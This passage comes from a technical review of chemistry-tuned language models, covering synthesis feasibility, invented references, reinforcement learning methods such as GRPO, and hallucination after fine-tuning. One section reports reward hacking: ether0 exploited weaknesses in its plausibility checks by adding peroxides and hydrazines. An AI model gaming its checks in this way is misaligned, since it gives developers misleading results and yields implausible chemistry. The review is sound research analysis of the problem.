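Feasibility fell steeply as routes became longer. A route usually fails if any one of its steps fails, so small error rates compound. If each step independently has a 95% chance of working, a four-step route has an 81% chance (0.95⁴) and a nine-step route has a 63% chance (0.95⁹). For 90% of nine-step routes to work, each step would need a 98.8% chance of working.

The next table gives the reported results for the fine-tuned Magistral Small. The last column shows the success rate per step that would produce each result. The calculation uses the middle of each range, and exactly nine steps for the last row.

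| Steps in the route | Feasible routes | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 3–4 | 82.7% | 94.7% |
| 5–6 | 68.9% | 93.5% |
| 7–8 | 52.3% | 91.7% |
| 9 or more | 36.5% | 89.4% |

The implied rate in the last column falls as routes get longer, whereas compounding alone would leave it constant. The steps in long routes therefore seem to be less reliable as well as more numerous. One likely reason is that long routes lead to complicated molecules, which have more groups that can react in the wrong place. Another is that steps depend on each other. Chemists often cap a reactive group with a temporary "protecting group", and a cap that survives the second step may come off too early in the fifth. The last figure is the least certain, because some routes in that group had more than nine steps. If the group averaged twelve steps, the implied rate would be about 92%.

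The researchers also asked all four versions for a route to part of halichondrin B, a large natural product. The untuned Ministral-8B proposed three steps, which an expert called "severely oversimplified". The fine-tuned Magistral Small proposed fifteen, and the expert thought the route could work with minimal changes. But even if each step had a 95% chance of working, the whole route would have less than a 50% chance.

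According to XtalPi's *SureRoute technical report* (2026), leading language models still often write confident, professionally worded synthesis routes that nobody could carry out, and greater scale does not remove the problem. XtalPi has an interest in this conclusion because it develops its own synthesis-planning system. The report also notes that a model can propose the same starting materials as the literature while ranking chemically dangerous alternatives highly.

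### Stereochemistry and invented references

Two molecules can have the same atoms and bonds but different arrangements in space, like a left and a right hand. Stereochemistry, the study of these arrangements, matters in medicine because the wrong form of a drug may be inactive or toxic. SMILES marks the arrangement around an atom with `@` or `@@`. Swapping the two usually gives another valid string, so a validity check can't detect the mistake.

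The fine-tuned Magistral Small made stereochemical errors in 1.8% of its outputs, down from 11.3% before training. Planning a synthesis that produces the right stereoisomer is harder. The study reports inadequate stereochemical control in 23.8% of the routes in one breakdown and 4.2% in another.

The two breakdowns also imply different numbers of faults per infeasible route. In the first, the failure rates for seven requirements add up to 108%, although only 25.6% of routes failed overall, so an infeasible route would have about four faults on average. In the second, the rates for six faults add up to 26.2%, so nearly every infeasible route had just one. Each rate in the first breakdown may be based only on the routes to which that requirement applied, but the researchers don't say so.

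The share of outputs containing an invented reference fell from 28.6% to 2.8% for Magistral Small, and from 31.2% to 13.7% for Ministral-8B. These are shares of outputs, not of references, so they do not show how likely a given citation is to be real.

The researchers also examined 100 failures of the fine-tuned Magistral Small. They attributed 37 to rare structures or reactions and 19 to chemistry published after the training data ended in early 2023. More than half of the failures therefore involved chemistry that the model had seen rarely or never, as the theory of facts seen once would predict. The model often failed to express suitable uncertainty about its subtler mistakes. It expressed low confidence in 78% of the cases with a syntax or basic validity error, but suitable uncertainty in only 42% of those with a stereochemical error or an implausible reaction.

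### Comparison with human experts

Five raters used a 1-to-5 scale to score answers from the models and from professional medicinal chemists. They knew who or what had written each answer in the first round, but not in the second, which used different answers.

| Quality | Model, source known | Chemists, source known | Model, source hidden | Chemists, source hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific accuracy | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
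| Synthetic feasibility | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Creativity | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Overall usefulness | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

When the raters did not know the source of the answers, the model's scores fell on all five qualities, while the chemists' scores stayed the same or rose slightly. The gap between the model and the chemists widened for accuracy, feasibility and usefulness, although Malikussaid and Nuha write that it narrowed. When the raters had to choose, they preferred the chemists' answers 57% of the time.

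The researchers call the model's creativity and reasoning "on par with human experts" because the differences were not statistically significant. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. They had planned an equivalence test, which is designed to support such a claim, but they report no result from it. The evidence that the chemists were better on the other qualities is also weak. The p-values were between 0.021 and 0.045, and none would pass the planned correction for multiple comparisons, which requires a p-value below about 0.008 for six comparisons.

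The choice of raters is a more serious problem. The paper calls them experienced medicinal chemists, but three specialise in regulatory affairs and quality assurance, a fourth in research and development and quality assurance, and the fifth is a computational chemist. They would be well placed to judge whether an answer is clear and professional. But judging whether a reaction would work takes experience of running reactions, and readers without that experience are the most likely to miss a fluent but false answer.

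### Did reasoning make the difference?

Fine-tuning raised validity by 46.8 percentage points in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and by 27.5 in Ministral-8B. Malikussaid and Nuha attribute the difference to Magistral Small's ability to work through a problem, which they think gives it a framework for applying what it has learned. But Magistral Small is also three times larger, and it might have gained more even without training in reasoning.

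They argue that size can't be the only cause, because the larger model was only slightly better before fine-tuning. The margins of error of the untuned models overlap on all three measures. For validity, the ranges are 41.3–50.1% for Ministral-8B and 46.2–55.0% for Magistral Small. But the same argument applies equally to reasoning, since Magistral Small could already reason before fine-tuning. Size and reasoning made little difference without chemical training, and the experiment cannot show which of them mattered once that training was added.

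Mistral built Magistral Small on Mistral Small 3.1, which has the same number of parameters but lacks the training in reasoning. Fine-tuning both on the same examples would have been a fairer test and come much closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. Instead, the study compared Magistral Small with Ministral-8B, a smaller model that was not trained to reason but was also prompted to reason step by step.

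The reported response times also cast doubt on whether longer deliberation explains the reasoning model's advantage. The fine-tuned Magistral Small took 10.9 seconds per answer on average, including nearly a second before the first token, and wrote 22.8 tokens per second. At that rate, it had time to write about 230 tokens, or perhaps 170 words, for the reasoning trace and the answer together. The same calculation gives about 250 tokens for the fine-tuned Ministral-8B. If these figures are right, the reasoning model did not write more than Ministral-8B.

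Other evidence suggests that reasoning can matter more than size in chemistry. ml-jku's *MolecularIQ Leaderboard* ranks models on questions about molecular structure whose answers a program can check, such as how many rings a molecule has. Qwen-3 8B, a reasoning model, scored 0.112, while two larger models without reasoning, Mistral-Small (24 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3.3 (70 billion), scored 0.083 and 0.090. These models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. On the same leaderboard, ChemDFM-R-14B, a reasoning model specialised in chemistry, scored 0.087, below the 0.131 of Qwen-3 14B, a general reasoning model of the same size, which is some reason for caution about chemical fine-tuning.

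### Conflicting figures

Several of the study's other numbers cannot all be correct. In the simplest case, the tasks came in groups of 100, so if a model gave one answer per task, the share of answers in the correct format would be a whole percentage. But the study reports 99.2% for simple modifications and 95.3% for single-step retrosynthesis, with margins of error that match samples of 100. Averaging several runs could produce such decimals, but the researchers do not mention repeated runs.

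The feasibility figures for short routes are also inconsistent. The fine-tuned Magistral Small succeeded on 87.5% of the single-step tasks but on 96.3% of routes with one or two steps. If the single-step tasks produced single-step routes, they would account for 12 or 13 failures among the one- and two-step routes. With that many failures, a 96.3% success rate would require about 340 short routes, but there were only 250 retrosynthesis tasks in total.

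The paper's memory figures are wrong, which matters to anyone who wants to run the model. The paper states that 24 billion weights take up 48 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but it reports a peak of 29.1 gigabytes for the full-precision model, on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. The researchers may have tested a compressed model without saying so, since weights stored at 8 bits would take up 24 gigabytes and fit within the reported peak. They also state that compression to 4 bits reduces memory use to 6.4 gigabytes, but the weights alone would need 12. The lower figure seems to come from reducing 29.1 by 78%.

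The reported loss of validity from this compression also varies, from 1.2 percentage points in one place to 3.8% in another. The confusion probably comes from the number 96.2. In one table, 96.2% is the validity of a version trained with 4-bit weights, which is 1.2 points below 97.4%. Elsewhere, it is the share of the original validity that remains after compression, which would be a loss of 3.8%.

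The adapter's reported size also does not match its description. The paper reports 8.39 million trainable weights for LoRA at rank 16 on all four attention matrices in each layer. Ministral-8B has 36 layers, so adapting only the query and output matrices at that rank would already add 9.4 million.

The timetable is also hard to explain. Mistral released Magistral Small in June 2025, and Malikussaid and Nuha submitted their paper on 9 July. The training times for the eight LoRA settings they compared on this model add up to 2,411 hours, or about 100 days on the eight processors they describe. To finish by then, they would have needed at least three of these eight-processor machines running at once, not counting the experiments with smaller data sets.

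The preprint's record lists only the version of 9 July 2025, described as the unabridged text of a paper for the ISPACS 2025 conference, so no later version resolves these problems. It is plausible that fine-tuning made both models considerably better at writing valid molecules and that feasible routes remained harder to produce. The exact percentages should not be relied on until another group repeats the experiment.

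## How does reinforcement learning teach a model to reason about chemistry?

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which depends on example answers, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has the model write its own. A program or a predictive model scores these answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Nobody needs to supply a reasoning trace, and the model can find solutions that no training example contains. This method has produced large gains on narrow chemical tasks. It works only if the model already gets some answers right, and it also reinforces wrong answers that are mistakenly scored highly.

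### Group relative policy optimisation

Most of these chemistry projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024, or a close variant. The model answers each question several times, often four. Each attempt receives a reward r, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

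Suppose a model predicts the product of a reaction four times, and only the first attempt is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely.

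| Right answers in a group of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

If all four attempts get the same reward, none is better than average and the group provides no training signal. Learning from hard questions therefore takes many attempts. A model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly will produce a right answer in only about 4% of its groups. With a 50% chance, 87.5% of the groups will contain both right and wrong answers.

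GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability and applies a small penalty as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself, but neither restraint depends on the chemistry. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a false statement in the reasoning trace becomes more likely if the attempt happens to end in the right answer, unless a separate reward discourages it.

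### The problems and checks behind ether0

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, used GRPO to train ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters that it released in June 2025. The researchers started from Mistral Small, a general model that had not been trained to reason, and did no further pretraining on chemical text (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025, *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*). The answer to every problem they used is a molecule or a reaction.

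Their preprint reports 640,730 problems, but Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) give 577,790 in the version of the same title for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The figures here are from the preprint because it breaks the problems down by task. Its task counts add up to 631,879, so its total is also slightly uncertain.

| Who or what checks the answer | Tasks | Problems |
|---|---|---|
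| A program compares it with a known molecule | Writing the structure for a systematic name, predicting a reaction's product, identifying a molecule from a description or from its formula and natural source | 264,511 |
| A program tests it against stated requirements | Completing a SMILES string, proposing a molecule with a given formula, or with a given formula and functional groups | 168,290 |
| A predictive model judges it | Making a molecule more or less soluble, single-step retrosynthesis | 183,229 |
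| A program compares it with the right option in a multiple-choice question | Safety, scent, receptor binding, acidity, passage into the brain and other measured properties | 15,849 |

Exact code checks about 68% of the problems, predictive models check 29%, and 2.5% are multiple choice. Even the code sometimes accepts approximate answers. When ether0 has to identify a natural compound from its formula and source, it gets the full reward for any molecule with a similarity score of at least 0.7 to the correct one.

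For retrosynthesis, the starting materials must appear in a catalogue of purchasable compounds. The Molecular Transformer, an older model that predicts reaction products, must also predict that these materials give the target. The solubility scores are predictions too, and a program generated the retrosynthesis targets by applying standard reaction templates to fragments from a catalogue. Narayanan and colleagues' description of their problems as experimentally grounded therefore fits the tasks scored by predictive models less well than the others.

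### Training in four stages

The first stage taught Mistral Small roughly how to reason and to answer in SMILES. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to solve some of the problems and kept the reasoning traces that looked relevant and ended in a valid string. They kept traces with wrong answers too, because R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many tasks and this stage was meant to provide a starting point for reinforcement learning more than to make the model accurate. Long traces slowed the later training without improving the model's accuracy, so the researchers had Mistral Small shorten them, with instructions to keep steps such as checking a result or trying another approach. This left 14,021 short traces for supervised fine-tuning.

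In the second stage, they used GRPO to train separate specialists because the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. They report seven specialists, but their table of training settings lists eight: one for all multiple-choice questions, one for the three tasks that start from a molecular formula, and one for each of the other six tasks. Up to 90% of the groups in a batch gave no training signal. To reduce the number of such groups, they kept a list of problems that had recently produced both right and wrong answers and drew part of each batch from it. For the reaction-prediction specialist, the share of useful groups stayed above 40% with the list but fell to nearly 20% without it.

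In the third stage, the researchers combined the specialists by distillation, which means training one model on the output of others. They collected 186,010 correct answers with their traces from the specialists' training runs, added the 14,021 early traces, and fine-tuned a single model on the combined set.

The researchers first had to clean up the reasoning traces, which had deteriorated as accuracy rose. Some contained made-up chemicals, nonsense formatting or words in other alphabets. GPT-4.1 graded the traces, and the researchers removed the worst. After this filter removed Arabic characters, the next round of training produced Cyrillic ones, so the researchers added a rule against other scripts. Filtering raised test accuracy by a few percentage points. However, the researchers had instructed GPT-4.1 not to analyse the accuracy of scientific claims, so a tidy trace with false chemistry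 could pass.

The last stage was GRPO on all tasks together. It took four days on 384 NVIDIA H100 processors, and the model made about 1.3 million attempts. Another language model had reworded three-quarters of the problems, sometimes adding irrelevant details, to make ether0 less dependent on fixed phrasing. The final model matched or exceeded each specialist on that specialist's own task.

### What a wrong check teaches

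In GRPO, the reward is the only signal of whether an answer is chemically correct. Suppose the Molecular Transformer wrongly predicted that benzoic acid and acetic acid give aspirin. If ether0 proposed this route once, along with three workable routes that the checker rejected, the false route would have an advantage of +1.73 and each workable route −0.58. Random errors of this kind would mostly slow training. Systematic errors are worse because the same false answer is rewarded every time, so the model learns to produce it.

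The Molecular Transformer got 64.1% of ether0's reaction-prediction test right, though it is probably more reliable on the retrosynthesis targets, which came from standard reactions.

Narayanan and colleagues tried to exclude implausible molecules with hand-written rules, predictive models and a drug-likeness score, but their model exploited weaknesses in these checks. It added peroxides, which contain two linked oxygen atoms, to reach a required number of oxygens. It also added hydrazines, which contain two linked nitrogens, to make molecules more soluble. The researchers then switched to a stricter check, which rejects any molecule with a ring, or a small group of neighbouring atoms, that does not occur in their collection of known compounds. This blocks many absurd structures but can also reject a sound new one.

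Even so, too many answers contained nitro groups. These are common in real compounds, so they pass the check, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. The researchers removed answers with nitro groups and several other unwanted features from the distillation data for four tasks. For the last 50 steps of training, they also gave an extra point to correct answers without such features, making the possible rewards 0, 1 and 2. A correct answer with a nitro group still has an advantage of +1.73 if the other three attempts are wrong, but −1.73 if all three are correct and free of unwanted features.

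A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise. This kind of training can make a model right more often without rewarding it for abstaining.

### How well ether0 performs

On problems kept out of training, ether0 was more accurate than every other model tested on all the open-answer tasks. The other models included OpenAI's o1, versions of Claude, and the specialised models ChemDFM and TxGemma, all from 2025 or earlier. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 got 50.1% right, slightly below o1's 52.2%, but it scored higher than the general models when each question came with one worked example. The open-answer comparison somewhat favoured ether0, because the test also applied the check for unfamiliar rings and fragments, which only ether0 had been trained to pass.

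In reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70% after training on about 46,000 examples. The Molecular Transformer reached 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, but stayed below 30% when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller set. This comparison does not count the enormous amount of text in Mistral Small's pretraining, which the Molecular Transformer did not have.

ether0 also outperformed the average of four human experts on the open tasks. Two had doctorates in organic chemistry, one had a doctorate in chemical engineering, and one was a doctoral candidate. They could draw molecules but not search the internet or a database, so the result says little about chemists under normal working conditions.

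Narayanan and colleagues also trained a second model in the same way but without the reasoning in its training data, a comparison that Malikussaid and Nuha's study lacked. The version with reasoning did better on most tasks. The benefit was clearest when the model had to build a molecule from a formula or a set of functional groups, where it can count atoms and correct itself. Reasoning did not clearly help with changing solubility or completing SMILES strings.

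After this intensive training, ether0 is better described as a solver for certain kinds of problem than as a chemistry assistant. The training removed Mistral Small's ability to chat and follow general instructions, and the researchers do not expect ether0 to do well on inorganic chemistry. Tests by the developers of a competing model suggest that the loss was large. In *ChemDFM-R*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that ether0 scored 11.0 overall on ChemEval, a set of 36 chemistry tasks, while a general model with 14 billion parameters scored 57.7. Five chemists also rated answers to ten graduate-level questions based on recent papers, and gave ether0 1.56 out of 5 for chemical correctness and DeepSeek-R1 4.10.

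### A model must already be right sometimes

GRPO can't reinforce an answer that never appears, so the base model matters. In *MiST*, Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025) use "latent solvability" to describe the requirement that a model already give correct answers some probability. They regard reinforcement learning as amplifying abilities the model acquired earlier.

They tested this on two Qwen-2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the larger model, it still predicted 0% of reaction products correctly. They then added a middle stage called mid-stage scientific training (MiST). It consists of further pretraining on 2.9 billion tokens, mostly chemical text with SMILES strings inserted beside the names of compounds, followed by supervised fine-tuning on about a billion more. After this stage the model predicted 25.2% of the products correctly,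 and reinforcement learning added a smaller gain, raising the figure to 29.8%.

Bran and colleagues propose two scores to predict whether a model is ready. The symbolic competence score (SCS) measures whether it finds correct SMILES strings more probable than damaged ones. They took 10,000 molecules and made a corrupted copy of each string by deleting each grammar character, such as a bracket, with a probability of 20%. They then calculated the model's average log-probability per token for every string:

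SCS = (average for correct strings − average for damaged strings) / pooled standard deviation

An SCS of 0 means the model cannot distinguish correct strings from damaged ones. If the values for both sets follow a normal distribution, a score of 2 means the average correct string is more probable than about 98% of the damaged ones. The chemical competence score (CCS) applies the same formula to written statements. It compares true descriptions of molecules with copies in which one sentence comes from the description of another molecule. The middle stage raised the larger model's SCS from 0.97 to 1.74 and its CCS from 0.41 to 0.78.

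The best-known result, a rise from 10.9% to 63.9% in naming the type of an organic reaction, compares the smaller model's score with the larger model's. The table gives the results for each model when prompted to reason.

| Stage | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 12.1% |
| After further pretraining | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 17.5% | 30.1% |
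| After reinforcement learning on reaction naming | 46.8% | 63.9% |

Here reinforcement learning supplied most of the improvement. The reasoning mattered too. When the final 7-billion-parameter model had to answer without reasoning first, it got only 26.4% right, though that format was less familiar to it. The training also narrowed the model's abilities, and its accuracy in predicting products fell from 25.2% to 12.6%.

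Bran and colleagues conclude that an SCS above 1.5 is necessary for reinforcement learning to unlock reasoning. The evidence for an exact threshold is weak, because the correlations between the SCS before reinforcement learning and accuracy afterwards are 0.64 and 0.60 and come from variants of only two base models. The score can also be misleading. After training on crystal structures, the smaller model's SCS dropped to 0.119, but it wrote the correct SMILES string for 50.4% of systematic names, compared with 52.7% before.

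The general idea is more convincing than the threshold. The version of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model that Bran and colleagues tested had an SCS of 2.32, higher than several models up to three times its size, which may help explain why FutureHouse succeeded with that base. In an early experiment, Narayanan and colleagues trained it on retrosynthesis without any example traces, and it went from no correct answers to some. This is compatible with latent solvability, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a short test but succeed dozens of times over a long training run.

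### What the rewards add to worked examples

In *Chem-R*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab and several universities, trained Llama 3.1, a general model with 8 billion parameters, in three phases. The first was supervised fine-tuning on chemical questions and answers without reasoning. For the second, a larger Llama model compared successful and failed attempts at each task and wrote a step-by-step protocol with warnings about common mistakes. It then used the protocol and the correct answer to write a reasoning trace leading to that answer. The researchers kept a trace only if the larger model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The third phase was GRPO, with more practice on the tasks where the smaller model was weakest.

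They also tested versions that had gone through only some of the phases. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Structure from name | Reaction product | Retrosynthesis | Choice of reagents | High or low yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| GRPO only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Questions and answers only | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| All three phases | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

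GRPO alone achieved nothing on the three tasks in which the model had to write a molecule, as expected from latent solvability. It helped on the reagent and yield tasks, where the model chooses from a few options and a guess is sometimes right.

The version trained only on questions and answers equalled or beat Wang and colleagues' full model on six of the nine tasks, so for accuracy, the results don't support their description of all three phases as essential. The later phases made a large difference only to reagents and yields. Part of the gain in yields probably came from learning how to answer, since the earlier version scored 0.11 on questions with two options, where guessing at random would score about 0.5. The later phases also added a reasoning trace that a chemist can read. The larger model needed the right answers to write good traces. When it wrote them without the answers, the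 score for reaction products after the second phase was 0.13 instead of 0.69.

ChemDFM-R, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Suzhou Laboratory, relies even more on knowledge acquired before reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues further pretrained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 101 billion tokens about chemistry. A program had labelled the functional groups in 30 million molecules and how those groups changed in 7 million reactions. In samples of 100, experts found 98% of the molecule labels and 89% of the reaction labels correct.

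After instruction fine-tuning, the researchers prepared the model for reinforcement learning with a mixture of about 70% direct answers, 22% descriptions of functional groups written as reasoning, and 8% reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They gave those two models the correct answers before generating the traces. For the last stage, they used DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. A badly formatted answer scored 0, a wrong one 1 and a correct one 2.

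The overall ChemEval score rose from 57.7 for the general model to 70.7 after the chemical pretraining and instructions, and to 73.8 after the reasoning stages. On SciKnowEval, another collection of chemistry tasks, the reasoning stages slightly lowered the score, from 69.7 to 69.1. These stages improved performance on molecules and reactions but hurt it on questions about text, which the reinforcement learning did not include.

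Some developers build a reasoning model for chemistry without using reinforcement learning themselves. In *MOFReasoner*, Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases and other molecules. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Larger teacher models wrote most of the 35,800 training examples from over 8,000 research articles and 500 reviews. Teacher accuracy exceeded 90% with a paper to consult, compared with about 50% on general chemistry questions without one.

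Experts scored the answers point by point, with deductions for errors. MOFReasoner scored 25.5, DeepSeek-R1 18.5 and GPT-4.5 16. All three made 25 or 26 correct points, so counting only those would barely have separated them. MOFReasoner led because it made only one wrong or controversial point and no serious errors, whereas DeepSeek-R1 made nine of each.

### Rewarding the steps of a reaction

The rewards for ether0 and Chem-R depend on the final answer. In *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models*, Dang, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead reward each step of a reaction mechanism, the sequence of small changes that make up a reaction. In the synthesis of aspirin, for example, an oxygen of salicylic acid attacks acetic anhydride to form a short-lived intermediate, which then breaks apart. A program can check more of a model's work when the model has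 to write every intermediate than when it writes only the product.

They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a general-purpose model with 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 3,650 mechanisms with explanations. The model that wrote the explanations was given the whole mechanism but instructed to write as if it were predicting the next step. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 reactions with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits changes to the probability of a whole answer instead of each token.

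Each correct intermediate earns 1 point, a valid but wrong molecule 0.1, and an unreadable or missing one 0. The reward is the average over the steps of the true mechanism. If a mechanism has four steps and the model gets two right, writes a valid but wrong third and omits the fourth, it receives (1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.525. A reward for the final product alone would be 0, so step rewards help the model learn from problems it can't yet solve. Step rewards also give slightly more for a plausible false intermediate than for none.

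On 500 reactions similar to the training data, the share of correct steps rose from 0% to 21.5%, and the share of valid SMILES strings from 28.7% to 88.6%. The researchers also built a harder test of 319 problems from a Japanese workbook on reaction mechanisms, in which the model had to give every important intermediate and the product.

| Problem set | Base model | After training | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
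|---|---|---|---|
| A: fundamental reactions (78 problems) | 6.9% | 8.3% | 22.3% |
| B: graduate level (131 problems) | 3.8% | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| C: research problems (110 problems) | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The gain on set A is about one problem, and the trained model did worse than its base on the other two sets. The supervised stage alone had lowered the rate of exact matches. Dang and colleagues attribute this drop to a tendency to write too many steps. The benefit was clearer when the model was also given the final product and only had to fill in the intermediates. The trained model then solved eight problems in set A (10.3%), while the base model solved one. Exact matching may be too strict, because a chemist might accept a different pathway.

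The training data explain some of the failures. Fewer than 0.1% of the reactions in the largest source were pericyclic, meaning that bonds shift around a ring in a single step. The researchers had Gemini write extra examples of pericyclic and radical reactions, but the trained model still found none of the 139 pericyclic intermediates in the test, even with eight attempts at each problem.

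## Can fine-tuning on new facts damage what a model already knew?

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Several groups have shown this with encyclopedic facts, mostly in small models that answer without a reasoning trace. There is much less direct evidence for chemistry assistants, so most conclusions about them are inferences.

### Known and unknown facts

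Later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) at the Technion and Google Research. The researchers first had to find out which facts a model knew. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, simple questions generated from the Wikidata database, such as where a town is. They put each question in ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness, 170 answers per question in total. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

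| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right in every prompt | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right in some prompts | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The sorting seems to have worked. After fine-tuning, the model never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

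Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known facts quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. After five to ten passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and its accuracy on test questions was at its highest. By 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, but its test accuracy had fallen. The test questions covered facts outside the training set, so the model could answer them only from what it already knew. A linear formula described the results well:

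accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy for such a set also fell 4.2 points, from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end. Training on unknown facts alone was much worse, lowering accuracy on highly known facts from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8%.

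Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, and so did removing the unknown facts. The researchers also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". At its best stopping point, that model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, but wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

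### What happens to the old facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with newer models to find the cause. They count a wrong answer as a "hallucination" only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. Most of their results come from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which they trained on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country a place is in or the original language of a book. They tested it on other highly known facts of the same kinds.

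Accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% during the first one or two passes, while the model was learning the required answer format. It then fell to 78% as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself.

Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended at 85–86% accuracy, compared with 95–97% when they trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell more on maybe-known facts, which the models recalled less reliably, dropping from about 64% to 43% in the small model and by 18–19 points in the larger ones.

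### Habit, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations for the loss. First, supervised fine-tuning rewards an answer to every training question, including those the model has no basis for answering, so the model may learn a habit of answering whether or not it has a basis for the answer. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation in 2024, partly because the harm spread to kinds of question that were not in the training set. Second, the model's capacity may be limited, so that new facts push out old ones once the weights have little room left. Third, new facts may interfere with similar old ones. A model represents similar things in similar ways, so changing what it has stored about one town can disturb what it has stored about another.

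To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model about places that do not exist. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place to a real country and trained the model on between 1,000 and a million of these facts. The model learned all of them in every case. Training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on random labels lowered it by no more than 4 points at any scale.

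If habit or capacity were the main cause, both kinds of name should have done similar damage. The researchers also made two intermediate kinds by replacing pieces of the name-like names with random pieces, and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Made-up names | Similarity to real cities before training | Accuracy lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
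| Recombined names, two pieces randomised | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Recombined names, one piece randomised | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The similarity figure compares the model's internal representations of the names, and a value of 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The loss rises with similarity at every step.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a key and the model scores every possible answer to that key. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also changes Milan's score for Greece:

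change in score = η · a · ρ

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step, a depends on the answers involved, and ρ is the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when another country's score overtakes Italy's. The effects of many new facts partly cancel out, so the total disturbance grows roughly with the square root of their number. A hundred times as many facts would disturb Milan's scores about ten times as much. The model first loses facts whose right answer has only a small lead, which fits the heavier losses among maybe-known facts. The derivation assumes, among other things, that no two new facts share an answer. Some did in the experiments, so the theory predicts which facts are most at risk but not how many the model will lose.

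The evidence for interference is strong, but it does not fully rule out habit. The model could answer all the held-out questions before training, so they don't test whether it also became more likely to answer questions it should decline.

### Keeping the old facts

Kaplan and colleagues' most successful remedy was self-distillation, in which a model learns partly from the output of an earlier copy of itself. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy of it. They then continued training on known and unknown facts together, with an added penalty:

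loss = prediction loss + λ · (divergence from the earlier copy's probabilities)

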